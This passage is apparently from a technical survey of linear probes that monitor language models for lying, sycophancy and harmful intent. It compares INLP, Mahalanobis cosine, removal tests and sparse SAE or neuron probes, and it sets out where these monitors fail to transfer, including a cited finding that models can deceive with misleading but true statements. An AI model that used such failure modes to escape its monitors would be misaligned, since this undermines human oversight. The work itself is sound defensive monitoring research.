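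Ying and colleagues used INLP in two stages. In the first, they trained probes on all domains together, removing each probe's direction before training the next. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each was accurate across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading.

They also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional statements. The paper gives inconsistent totals for the directions removed, but the procedure is the same throughout. In the second stage, they applied INLP to each domain separately. Most of the directions they found were accurate on new examples from the same domain but close to chance on all the other domains.

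These results are direct evidence that the truth signal is spread across several directions. Earlier studies inferred from failed transfer that a probe must have learned the wrong direction, but these results identify the alternatives. A probe that loses access to one accurate direction can learn another, and only some of the directions that are accurate in one domain also work in others. The five general directions may not be five separate features, since INLP can find several directions that read the same feature, but there are still several accurate probes to choose from.

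It is less clear whether the specific directions represent truth. A language model generated most of the statements in the five types, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this could have introduced spurious cues. For example, if false definitions tended to use certain phrases, a direction for those phrases would be accurate on new definitions but useless for the other types. Such a direction would transfer poorly whether we called it a specific form of truth or a spurious feature.

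The LEACE experiments revealed directions between these extremes. After erasing truth in one domain, Ying and colleagues trained new probes on the others. These probes were still almost perfect within their own domains, but they now transferred to some domains and failed completely on others. Both the erased domain and the training domain affected which transfers failed. LEACE removes at most one direction each time, so some of the earlier transfer must have depended on a direction that the probes did not need in their own domain.

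To estimate how many domains share each part of the signal, the researchers fitted a model in which the AUROC above chance is a sum of contributions from shared subspaces. The best fit assigned the largest contributions to subspaces shared by three to six domains. This estimate depends on the assumption that contributions add up and are never negative, so the model can't describe transfer below chance, such as the 0.28 result.

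### Is the general direction only a sum of specific ones?

Suppose each domain has its own truth direction, perpendicular to all the others, and activations from one domain do not vary along another domain's direction. The sum of these directions then separates true from false in every domain. A probe trained on all the domains would find this sum and seem general, but a probe trained without one of them would perform at chance on that domain.

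Azizian and colleagues' results look much like this. A probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as one made by adding the weights of seven separate probes, but a probe trained on six tasks did not transfer well to the seventh. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones.

In the simplest version of this explanation, INLP would find only one general direction. Removing a sum with positive weights forces the next direction to have a negative or zero weight in at least one domain, so it can't be accurate in all of them. Ying and colleagues found five general directions. This would rule out the simplest version if each INLP round removed only truth information, but logistic regression also corrects for nuisances. A sum could also produce several general directions if each domain had several truth directions of its own, as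 the second stage of their experiment suggests.

Transfer to a domain absent from training is a better test. A probe trained only on definitional statements contains no direction specific to empirical ones, so its AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements must come from something the two types share. This rules out the possibility that the direction covering all five types of truth is just a sum of directions specific to each type. A direction that also covers sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying could still plausibly be such a sum, because it has appeared only when the training data included both kinds of lying. Leaving each kind of lying out of the joint training in turn would help settle this.

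In a steering experiment, Ying and colleagues applied truth directions to the output of one layer of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and asked it factual questions. They compared the log-probability of each correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, whereas the general direction reduced it by 0.07.

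These effects were small, corresponding to a rise of about 5 per cent and a fall of about 7 per cent in the ratio of the two probabilities. They were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11. The helpful directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

This pattern fits the idea that the model uses specific directions and that the general one is only a convenient sum. But the test favoured the specific directions, because it used factual questions and many of those directions came from factual datasets. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one, so the harm may come from mixing sycophancy with factual truth rather than from anything special about general directions. The directions also came from logistic regression, which steered far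 less effectively than the difference of means in Marks and Tegmark's tests on a 13-billion-parameter model. Even a direction that steers poorly can be useful for monitoring.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues compared both versions of several models and found that post-training weakened the connection between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 in the chat version of Llama-70B and 0.59 in that of Llama-8B. The probes' directions also became less similar.

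The Qwen models showed the same change in the probes' directions only when the researchers trained the probes with a much stronger L2 penalty, so part of the result depends on the training method. Ying and colleagues propose that the change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but the comparison shows only that the change in directions and the increase in sycophancy occur together. Even in the base models, transfer was too weak for reliable detection.

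Some changed answers may also not be lies. A model that is unsure of a physics question has reason to reconsider when a physics professor disagrees, and the model did change its answer less often when it was more confident. But restricting the data to confident original answers gave similar results. Probes trained on these examples could also distinguish changed from unchanged answers almost perfectly, so the activations still contained some information about the difference.

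### What happens when the definition of lying changes

The definition matters even more for the expectation-inverted data, because a true statement counts as a lie. A perfect detector of false statements would have an AUROC of 0 under these labels. If we relabel the data by literal truth, every AUROC becomes 1 minus its old value. The AUROC of the probe trained on expectation-inverted data then rises from 0.28 to 0.72 on the five types, which suggests that the probe had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

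In the other direction, probes trained on ordinary truth could barely distinguish true from false statements after the instruction to be dishonest. Their AUROC was about 0.55, and swapping which statements count as lies would only change it to about 0.45. The instruction must therefore have changed how the activations of true and false statements differ.

Bürger and colleagues' formula may explain this if p stands for the instruction instead of negation. True and false statements would then differ along t_G + t_P under an ordinary prompt and along t_G − t_P under the dishonest one. If the two components are equally strong, a probe trained under the ordinary prompt would perform at chance under the dishonest one, as with the XOR. This explanation is incomplete, because it predicts chance performance in both directions of transfer rather than 0.28 in one of them.

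The labels also determine what a general probe has to learn. To do well on all of Ying and colleagues' domains, the joint probe must score true statements as more honest than false ones under ordinary prompts, and do the reverse under the dishonest prompt. A direction for literal truth can't do both, so the joint probe needs a component like t_P, which reverses with the instruction, perhaps because it tracks whether a statement is what the user asked for. A developer who wants to detect false statements regardless of instructions would need the component that doesn't reverse.

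Neither version would necessarily catch deception that involves no falsehood. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. In such cases, even a probe whose direction for literal truth generalised perfectly would be measuring the wrong concept.

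## How can one tell whether a probe has found a stable readout?

### What a random network can do

A network with random weights can support an accurate linear probe if it is wide enough. Each of its coordinates is a fixed nonlinear function of the input, and many quantities, such as an object's position in a picture, are weighted averages of such functions. A probe on d random coordinates approximates this average from d samples, so the smallest squared error it can reach shrinks in proportion to 1/d. This explains why a random network could match a trained one in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues described earlier.

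How wide the network must be depends on the concept. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, an image model with 768-number activations, for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. The probe explained 88 per cent of the variation in those positions. On a randomly initialised copy of the model, it explained 66 per cent after they tuned the probe's penalty. Random features probably give much less information about whether a sentence is true, but a developer can check this by training the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the language model.

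### Three tests of where the signal lies

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests. The first two measure how much of the activations' variation follows the concept, and the third measures transfer directly.

Reverse predictivity swaps the probe's input and output. The researcher predicts the activation x from the concept variables z with the best linear fit, x̂ = Wz + μ, and computes

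R²_rev = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (total variance of x).

A value near 1 means that the concept variables account for almost all the variation in the activations. Often this is unattainable, because r independent variables can explain no more variance than the r leading principal components hold. (These are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most.) If λᵢ is the variance along component i, the ceiling is

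C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

and the ratio R²_rev / C_r allows a fairer comparison between networks.

Spectral concentration measures whether the leading components follow the concept, regardless of how much variance each one holds:

SC = (R²₁ + … + R²_r) / r,

where R²ᵢ is the share of component i's variance that the concept variables explain linearly.

For transfer across conditions, the researcher trains a probe w_A in condition A and measures, in condition B,

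ρ(A→B) = correlation between w_A·x and z.

The transfer test for the simulation's 1,024-unit networks trained the probe on values of the two hidden variables near the centre of their range, tested it on values near the edge, and measured performance with R² instead of the correlation.

| Network | Forward R² (ordinary probe) | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
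| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | near 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Weight decay penalises large weights. Reading a variable from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so weight decay makes the network less likely to store variables along such directions.

Reverse predictivity clearly separates these networks, which an ordinary probe cannot do, but it predicts transfer poorly. The network trained without weight decay had a reverse predictivity of only 0.78 yet lost almost no accuracy at the edge of the range, and even the random network kept most of its accuracy there.

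On the drawn scenes, DINOv3 scored well above its random copy on the first two tests, but far below the simulation's trained networks. Its reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the random copy. In one of the two drawing styles, this was 35 per cent of the ceiling for DINOv3 and 5 per cent for the random copy. Spectral concentration over the top 32 components was 0.17 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for the random copy. When probes trained on one drawing style were tested on the other, the correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the random copy, so the direction had partly transferred. The calibration had not transferred, because the activations had a different scale in the new style. The probes' raw predictions there were useless, with an R² as low as −58.8.

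Larger models did not score higher on reverse predictivity. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A larger model represents more things, so any given set of variables takes up a smaller share of its activations.

For the same reason, a concept can fail the first two tests and still be easy to read. Suppose a concept moves activations by +1 or −1 along one direction, with noise of standard deviation 0.25, and nine unrelated features vary along perpendicular directions, each with a variance of 11. The reverse R² is 0.01, against a ceiling of 0.11, and the spectral concentration is zero. Yet a probe along the concept's direction is right 99.997 per cent of the time, and changes in the other nine features can't affect its output.

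Ying and colleagues plotted language model activations along the directions of greatest variance and found true and false statements thoroughly mixed, even though probes could separate them almost perfectly.

A high reverse R² can also mislead. Suppose all the harmful prompts in a dataset are instructions, most of the harmless ones are questions, and sentence type dominates the activations. The label "harmful" will then have a high reverse R² only because it correlates with sentence type. Kutluozen and colleagues treat their tests as necessary conditions for the strong claim that the chosen variables dominate the representation linearly, but a monitor can work even if that claim is false.

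### Comparing two probes on the target data

The cosine between two probes' weight vectors treats all directions in activation space alike, including those along which activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues instead used the Mahalanobis cosine, which takes the covariance matrix Σ of the test data into account:

M(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)).

The probe w_A comes from the source domain and w_B from the target domain. M is the correlation between their scores on the target data, since the numerator is the covariance of those scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

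If activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 1 and 0.01, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests they are nearly opposite. But the second coordinate barely changes, so it adds little to either score. The Mahalanobis cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83, and the probes rank most examples similarly. In another domain, where the second coordinate also has a variance of 1, the Mahalanobis cosine would be −0.8 as well.

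Probes often have large weights on coordinates that barely vary, because the training data hardly constrain those weights and a weak penalty does little to shrink them. Ying and colleagues used a weak penalty, and the variance of their 8,192-dimensional activations was concentrated in fewer than 200 dimensions.

Across pairs of truth and lying datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted the transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero even for pairs with very different AUROCs, such as 0.99 and 0.60. In simulations with five kinds of data distribution, the R² was at least 0.95 for the Mahalanobis cosine and as low as 0.01 for the ordinary cosine.

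Ying and colleagues do not explain why the relationship between Mahalanobis cosine and transfer AUROC is so close to a straight line, but a simple case gives nearly the same result. Suppose the two classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, and the target-trained probe is the best possible one, with an AUROC of 0.98. Mahalanobis cosines of 0.41, 0.71 and 0.89 then correspond to transfer AUROCs of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.94. A straight line from 0.50 at a cosine of 0 to 0.98 at a cosine of 1 would give 0.70, 0.84 and 0.93.

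Computing the Mahalanobis cosine requires activations from the target domain and labels to train a second probe there. Those labels could be used to test the first probe directly, and two hundred labelled examples are enough to estimate an accuracy of about 80 per cent to within 6 percentage points. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one. If the second probe works well and has a low Mahalanobis cosine with the first, the concept is readable in the new domain but the first probe has the wrong direction for it. A high value doesn't show that the old threshold still works, because the measure is a correlation between the two probes' scores and ignores shifts in the average score.

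### Comparing a concept's directions in two contexts

A related approach leaves out the trained probes and uses the cosine α between the concept's differences of class means in two contexts, u_A and u_B, as in the XOR example. *How are linear representations learned?* shows that a difference-of-means probe from context A has an error rate in context B of about

error ≈ Φ(−α·‖u_B‖ / 2σ_B),

where ‖u_B‖ is the distance between the class means in context B and σ_B is the standard deviation of the probe's scores within a class. If the means are four standard deviations apart, the error is 2 per cent for α = 1, 16 per cent for α = 0.5 and 50 per cent for α = 0.

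Under the same formula, directions with a low cosine can still transfer well. If the means are ten standard deviations apart, an α of 0.3 gives an error of 7 per cent. The formula assumes that the developer has moved the threshold to the midpoint between the two class means in the new context. Keeping the old threshold may cause many more errors.

Neuroscientists measure the same kind of transfer in brain recordings by training a linear decoder on neural activity under some conditions and testing it under others. They call this measure cross-condition generalisation performance. *How are linear representations learned?* tests two concepts, whether an object is natural and whether it has limbs, in recordings from two areas of the macaque visual system, V4 and the later area IT. For both concepts, the directions were more parallel and the decoders transferred better in IT.

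This test can use contexts already in the training collection. A developer with labelled prompts on ten topics can train a probe on nine and test it on the tenth, leaving out each topic in turn. If the probe's direction depends on the topic, for instance through an XOR feature, accuracy will fall on the topic left out. The result is weak evidence about changes that the collection doesn't contain. Mishra and colleagues' medical probes, for example, lost little accuracy on unseen specialties but far more on another exam collection.

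### Retraining on resampled data

Resampling measures how much a probe's direction depends on the particular examples in its training set. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six kinds of moral content, such as care versus harm, on the language model OLMo-2 1B. Each probe had 2,048 weights but only 32 training pairs, each made up of a moral and a neutral sentence. To test a probe, Reblitz-Richardson drew 32 pairs from the original 32 with replacement, retrained the probe on them, and measured the cosine between the new direction and the original one. A probe counted as stable if the mean cosine over 200 repetitions was above 0.8.

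Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect at almost every layer, but the directions were less stable. In the first six layers, the mean cosines were about 0.74 to 0.80, and most fell below the threshold of 0.8. From the seventh layer on, nearly all exceeded it. This threshold is lenient. If resampling imitates the effect of collecting new data, then at this threshold the directions from two new sets of 32 pairs would each have a cosine of 0.8 with the ideal direction, but only about 0.64 with each other.

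More data makes the direction more repeatable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025, *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*) studied probes that separate examples of a concept from N random examples. They proved that the variance of the weights falls in proportion to 1/N, and confirmed this approximately for image, text, tabular and multimodal models. The difference of means gave the most stable directions for a given amount of computing time. But their theorem holds the concept examples fixed and varies only the random ones, so a direction can be perfectly repeatable and still reflect the quirks of, say, 50 pictures of stripes. They also cite earlier work in which different datasets for the same concept gave directions with low cosine similarity. Resampling a single dataset can't reveal this kind of disagreement.

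Probes with different weights can transfer equally well, so whether retrained probes make the same predictions on new inputs matters more than whether their weights match. Comparing their predictions requires no labels. If two yes-or-no probes disagree on 30 per cent of the inputs, exactly one is wrong on each of those inputs, so their average error rate is at least 15 per cent.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to turn agreement into an estimate of accuracy. For many changes of domain, the accuracies of different neural networks follow a line when transformed by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function:

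Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

The rates at which pairs of networks agree follow nearly the same line. One can therefore estimate a and b from agreement rates, using unlabelled inputs from the new domain, and then predict accuracy there from the known source accuracy. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a source accuracy of 95 per cent would predict a new accuracy of 87 per cent.

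Resampling is a poor way to produce the classifiers for this method. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that linear probes on the image model CLIP, when trained on different random tenths of the data, agreed almost as often on new images as on familiar ones, even though they were less accurate on the new ones. On corrupted images, the accuracy estimates were off by 36 per cent on average, compared with 15 per cent for probes that started from different random weights. The resampled probes probably relied on the same cues and made the same mistakes. Different starting weights help only if training stops before the probes converge, because a fully converged probe with an L2 penalty has a single solution.

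Agreement between probes is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Probes that all rely on question marks, for example, will agree on almost any input.

### Removing the direction

To test whether a network uses a probe's direction, researchers often subtract that direction from the activations and measure how much performance drops. Contrary to the usual interpretation, Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that a large drop doesn't imply that the network needs the concept, and the absence of a drop doesn't imply that it can do without it.

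Suppose a network writes the same binary value y into two coordinates, so that the activation is (y, y), and the probe reads the first one. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. The network's performance collapses if the rest of the network uses the first coordinate and doesn't change if it uses the second, even though the activation still contains y in both cases.

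Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On the bracket task, removing the probe's direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by almost a third, while a newly trained probe was as accurate as the original. In 58 of 60 such comparisons across networks and tasks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds the same pattern for the language a text is written in. Removing ten directions reduced the accuracy of the existing classifiers to between 24 and 36 per cent in three models, but new classifiers could still identify the language.

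A better removal test repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction until no linear probe does better than chance, as in INLP, and then compares the damage with that from removing equally many random directions. Two small pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy in this test, compared with less than 3 per cent for random directions. Some of the damage may come from other information that INLP also removed. Random directions don't fully control for this, because activations usually vary less along them than along the directions INLP removes.

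Most of the features a probe reads may not affect the output, even when the probe's direction does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues to Gemma-2-9B under an instruction to answer falsely. They ranked SAE latents by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only about 12 per cent of the top latents appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared latents changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing latents that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent.

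The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked the latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other, with 12 per cent for the shared latents and 8.5 per cent for the probe's own. Nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False", so removing the shared latents pushed the model towards answering "False" and did not make it more honest.

A probe that reads features the model itself uses may not transfer better than one that reads other features. Neither Jiang nor Tiwari and colleagues tested whether it does. A feature that drives the output, such as the plausibility of a text, can still be spurious. A monitor can also work well with a feature that has no effect on the output.

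### What each test can detect before deployment

The tests differ most in what they require from the domain where the probe will run.

| Test | Needed from the new domain | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration | Nothing | A concept that accounts for little of the variation in activations | Spurious features with high variance; reliable signals with low variance |
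| Mahalanobis cosine with a target-trained probe | Activations and labels | A concept that is readable there along a different direction | A shifted threshold |
| Transfer between known contexts | Nothing | Dependence on a difference that the data contain | Differences that the data do not contain |
| Cosine between resampled probes | Nothing | A direction that depends on chance features of a small sample | A cue shared by the whole source |
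| Disagreement between probes on new inputs | Activations | A minimum for the average error rate | Errors that the probes have in common |
| Removal followed by retraining | Nothing | Other directions that carry the signal | Which of those directions will transfer |

Several of these tests work better together. A developer who removes a probe's direction and trains a second probe on what remains has two accurate probes with perpendicular weights. These are less likely to share all their mistakes than two probes trained on resampled data, although both can still learn the same spurious correlation from the labels. The developer can then run both probes on unlabelled inputs from the new domain. The inputs on which they disagree are the most worth labelling by hand. To estimate the overall error rate, the developer also needs labels for a random sample, because the probes agree on inputs that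 both get wrong.

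## Do probes built on a few interpretable features generalise better?

Sparse probing is meant to prevent the problem that the tests above detect in existing probes, by giving the classifier only a few interpretable features. The usual argument for it is that SAE latents match concepts the network uses, and that a concept such as harmful intent is a simple function of a few of them. If so, a probe restricted to a few latents should rely on the ones that belong to the concept and not on minor correlations in the training data. A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, has 3,584 weights that can fit those correlations.

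Limiting a probe to a few interpretable latents doesn't guarantee that it will generalise better. The limit keeps the probe from adding up many small cues, but the probe can still use one large cue. Suppose half of the harmless training prompts are questions and none of the harmful ones are, while a latent for danger is active on 60 per cent of the harmful prompts and 15 per cent of the harmless ones. If all latents have the same strength when active, the class means differ by 0.5 for a question-mark latent and by 0.45 for the danger latent. A procedure that ranks latents by the size of this difference, as many do, chooses the question-mark latent first.

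### Detecting harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to perform better on new kinds of input, and tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They built 4,046 training examples from one collection of harmful requests and another of ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests came inside jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only for something harmless, such as its word count. A request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model complied.

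The 3,850 OOD examples came from other collections, including one of innocent requests that models often refuse by mistake. They contained jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that the training data lacked, and the researchers held back some of the stronger jailbreaks for this set.

| Probe | On the training source | On the OOD set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense probe | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC 0.999 |
| Best single SAE latent | Could not fit the training data | Usually well below the dense probe |
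| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly below the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 lower than on the activation | 0.04 to 0.05 lower |

Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs did worse because the SAE training data contained no chat replies. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap to the dense probe, and the best single latent then came close to the dense probe in some cases. Choosing latents by difference in means or with an L1 penalty gave similar results.

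The probe in the last row of the table can use every coordinate of the SAE's reconstruction, so a limit on the number of latents can't explain why it does worse. With the original SAEs, the gap was 0.0018 on held-out examples from the training source and 0.048 on the OOD set, about 27 times as large. The part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct made little difference on examples from the training source, but it mattered on the OOD set.

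### Why a spread signal did no harm

This experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that probes generalise poorly when the signal is spread over many features. No single latent captured harmful intent, so the signal was apparently spread over several. The dense probe had almost as many weights as training examples, so it had many ways to mix true signal with spurious cues. Yet it ranked the new prompts almost perfectly, and probes limited to a few features did worse.

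A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose 100 independent cues each have a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.6, and each has an even chance of losing its signal in the new domain. By the formula for many weak features, a probe that reads all 100 is almost always right on the training source and about 99.9 per cent accurate in the new domain. A probe that reads only 20 is 99.6 per cent accurate on the training source but only about 91 per cent accurate in the new domain, because too little signal remains when half of its cues fail. As in the earlier example, the benefit of reading more cues disappears if they fail together.

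Cleaning the training data also made the task easier. Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to find formatting differences between the two collections, such as question marks and prompts ending in brackets, and removed them before training. They acknowledge that a dense probe trained on the uncleaned data would presumably have learned these cues and transferred less well. But sparse probes would not necessarily have transferred better, because they could have selected the question-mark latent.

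The training data also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, which ruled out another shortcut, reacting to any mention of something dangerous. The result covers only one concept in one model, with training data that already excluded several easy mistakes. It also does not show whether the probe's threshold would have transferred.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much wider comparison on Gemma-2-9B and repeated its main parts on Llama-3.1-8B. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks ranged from judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page to judging whether one sentence followed logically from another. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They compared these probes with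 methods that used the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a developer who picks the method with the best validation score, and measured how much the test score changed when SAE probes were among the options. Trying many probes and reporting whichever did best on the test data could have exaggerated the benefit of SAEs. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated developer picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

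Kantamneni and Engels expected SAEs to help most when a good dense probe is hard to learn. So they reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. SAE probes had no meaningful average advantage in any of these settings. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being excited at first by apparent wins on very noisy datasets, which disappeared once they chose the method without looking at the test scores.

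An Anthropic team earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the comparison was uneven. The Anthropic team took each latent's highest value over all the tokens in a prompt, which makes sense if a latent represents one property. It did the same for each raw coordinate, which usually doesn't represent any one property. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this kind of pooling in their own tests, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when they added a dense probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

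The researchers tested eight tasks on data that differed from the training data, for example in language or in how people's names were written. Logistic regression on the raw activations did better overall. One probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then tested on French translations. The most relevant latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and didn't respond to the French one at all.

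They also checked whether spurious latents explained the poor transfer. For three tasks, one language model described the top eight latents and a second ranked them by relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the AUROC on the new data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. With 300 test examples, the smaller gain could be due to chance. For the third task, recognising politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight latents. The gains from pruning were much smaller than the losses from the change of domain, so most of the problem seems to come from relevant latents that stop responding in the new domain.

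### Some latents transfer when the dense probe fails

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for sparse probes. The researchers looked in Gemma 2 for a representation of whether a question can be answered. They trained their probes mainly on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages paired with questions that the passage may or may not answer. On further SQuAD examples, the dense probe was about 90 per cent accurate and the best single latents about 80 per cent.

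On other datasets, it was less predictable which kind of probe would do better. Both kinds did well on equations, some of which could not be solved from the values given. Probes on a few latents matched the dense probe on a second set of passages and questions. They did considerably better than the dense probe, which did badly, on questions about the age of either a famous actor or a person with an invented name. They did poorly on yes-or-no questions.

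A single latent can transfer where a dense probe fails, but the researchers learned which latents did so by testing them on the new datasets. The three best latents on SQuAD were among those that transferred well, but in general a high rank on the training data did not reliably predict transfer. Each dataset had latents that were more than 80 per cent accurate on it, but these were often not the ones selected by training on SQuAD. Combining up to five latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not improve on the best single latent on the other datasets.

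The label "answerable" also changed meaning between datasets. A SQuAD question is answerable if the passage contains the answer, whereas a question about an actor's age is answerable only if the model has stored information about that actor. A probe that perfectly detected whether the passage contained the answer would fail on the questions about actors. Heindrich and colleagues report accuracy, so a shift in the scores relative to the threshold could also explain some of the failures.

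Ten dense probes trained on different samples of SQuAD had very similar directions but varied widely in accuracy on the other datasets. The researchers also tried five alternative prompt templates on SQuAD, and none caused similar trouble for either kind of probe.

### Why a few latents are not enough

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations for their result and guess that more than one contributes. One is that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, even in an SAE that had found every concept the model uses. A sparse probe would then have to leave out part of the signal, as in the example with 100 cues. A vaguer version is that "harmful" just reflects the labellers' opinions, but then it would be surprising for a dense probe to transfer so well to other datasets.

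The SAE may also lack some of the directions that make up the concept, as the loss on reconstructed activations suggests, or split them into narrower latents, as the "living room" latent suggests. Splitting is particularly harmful because a latent outputs exactly zero below its threshold.

Suppose English mentions of a living room add a shared direction and an English one to the activation, and French mentions add the same shared direction and a French one. All three directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Projecting activations onto a direction halfway between the shared and English ones gives 1.41 for English mentions, 0.71 for French ones and 0 for other text. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, a dense probe along this direction would have an AUROC of almost 1 in English and 0.98 in French. An SAE latent that uses the same direction but outputs zero for anything below 1 would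 have an AUROC of 0.98 in English and 0.56 in French. The threshold that keeps the latent at zero on irrelevant text also zeroes most French mentions, because only the shared direction contributes to their projection.

Reading a latent before its threshold applies avoids this, and amounts to using a linear probe whose direction the SAE fixed in advance. Heindrich and colleagues read latents this way in their main experiments and found more useful latents, but the overall pattern of transfer didn't change. Barin-Pacela and colleagues propose replacing the SAE's encoder with sparse coding, which still needs a dictionary with the right directions.

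Smith and colleagues' remaining explanation is that the SAE represents spurious features just as well as relevant ones, so sparsity does not steer a probe toward the relevant ones. The question-mark latent is a clear example. But Smith and colleagues had already removed the spurious cues they found, and the pruning test by Kantamneni and colleagues suggests that spurious latents cause only a small part of the loss.

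A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's summary argued that even a perfect SAE might lose these comparisons. Kantamneni and Engels probed the same layer for all tasks, and a concept may have its own feature only at a different layer. A dense probe can combine many weakly related features at the wrong layer, which a sparse probe can't do. Another participant agreed in principle but doubted that it would make a big difference. The objection matters for judging SAEs as a way to understand networks. But for a developer who wants a monitor, the ability to use weakly related features is an advantage, as long as those features still predict the concept in the new domain.

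### Sparse probes on individual neurons

A sparse probe can use neurons instead of SAE features. Each transformer layer contains several thousand or more of these units, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Researchers long thought that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts, which was one reason for training SAEs.

Recent work disputes this. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what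 counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases.

If neurons are this readable, a sparse probe can use the network's own units and avoid an SAE's reconstruction errors. But a few neurons may not be enough, because a readable signal can still be spread across many of them. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

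Larger models may spread a concept's signal over more neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks of a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. These counts cover all the neurons a model needs for its next prediction, so they don't show how many carry any one concept. They still give no reason to expect a concept to involve fewer neurons in larger models.

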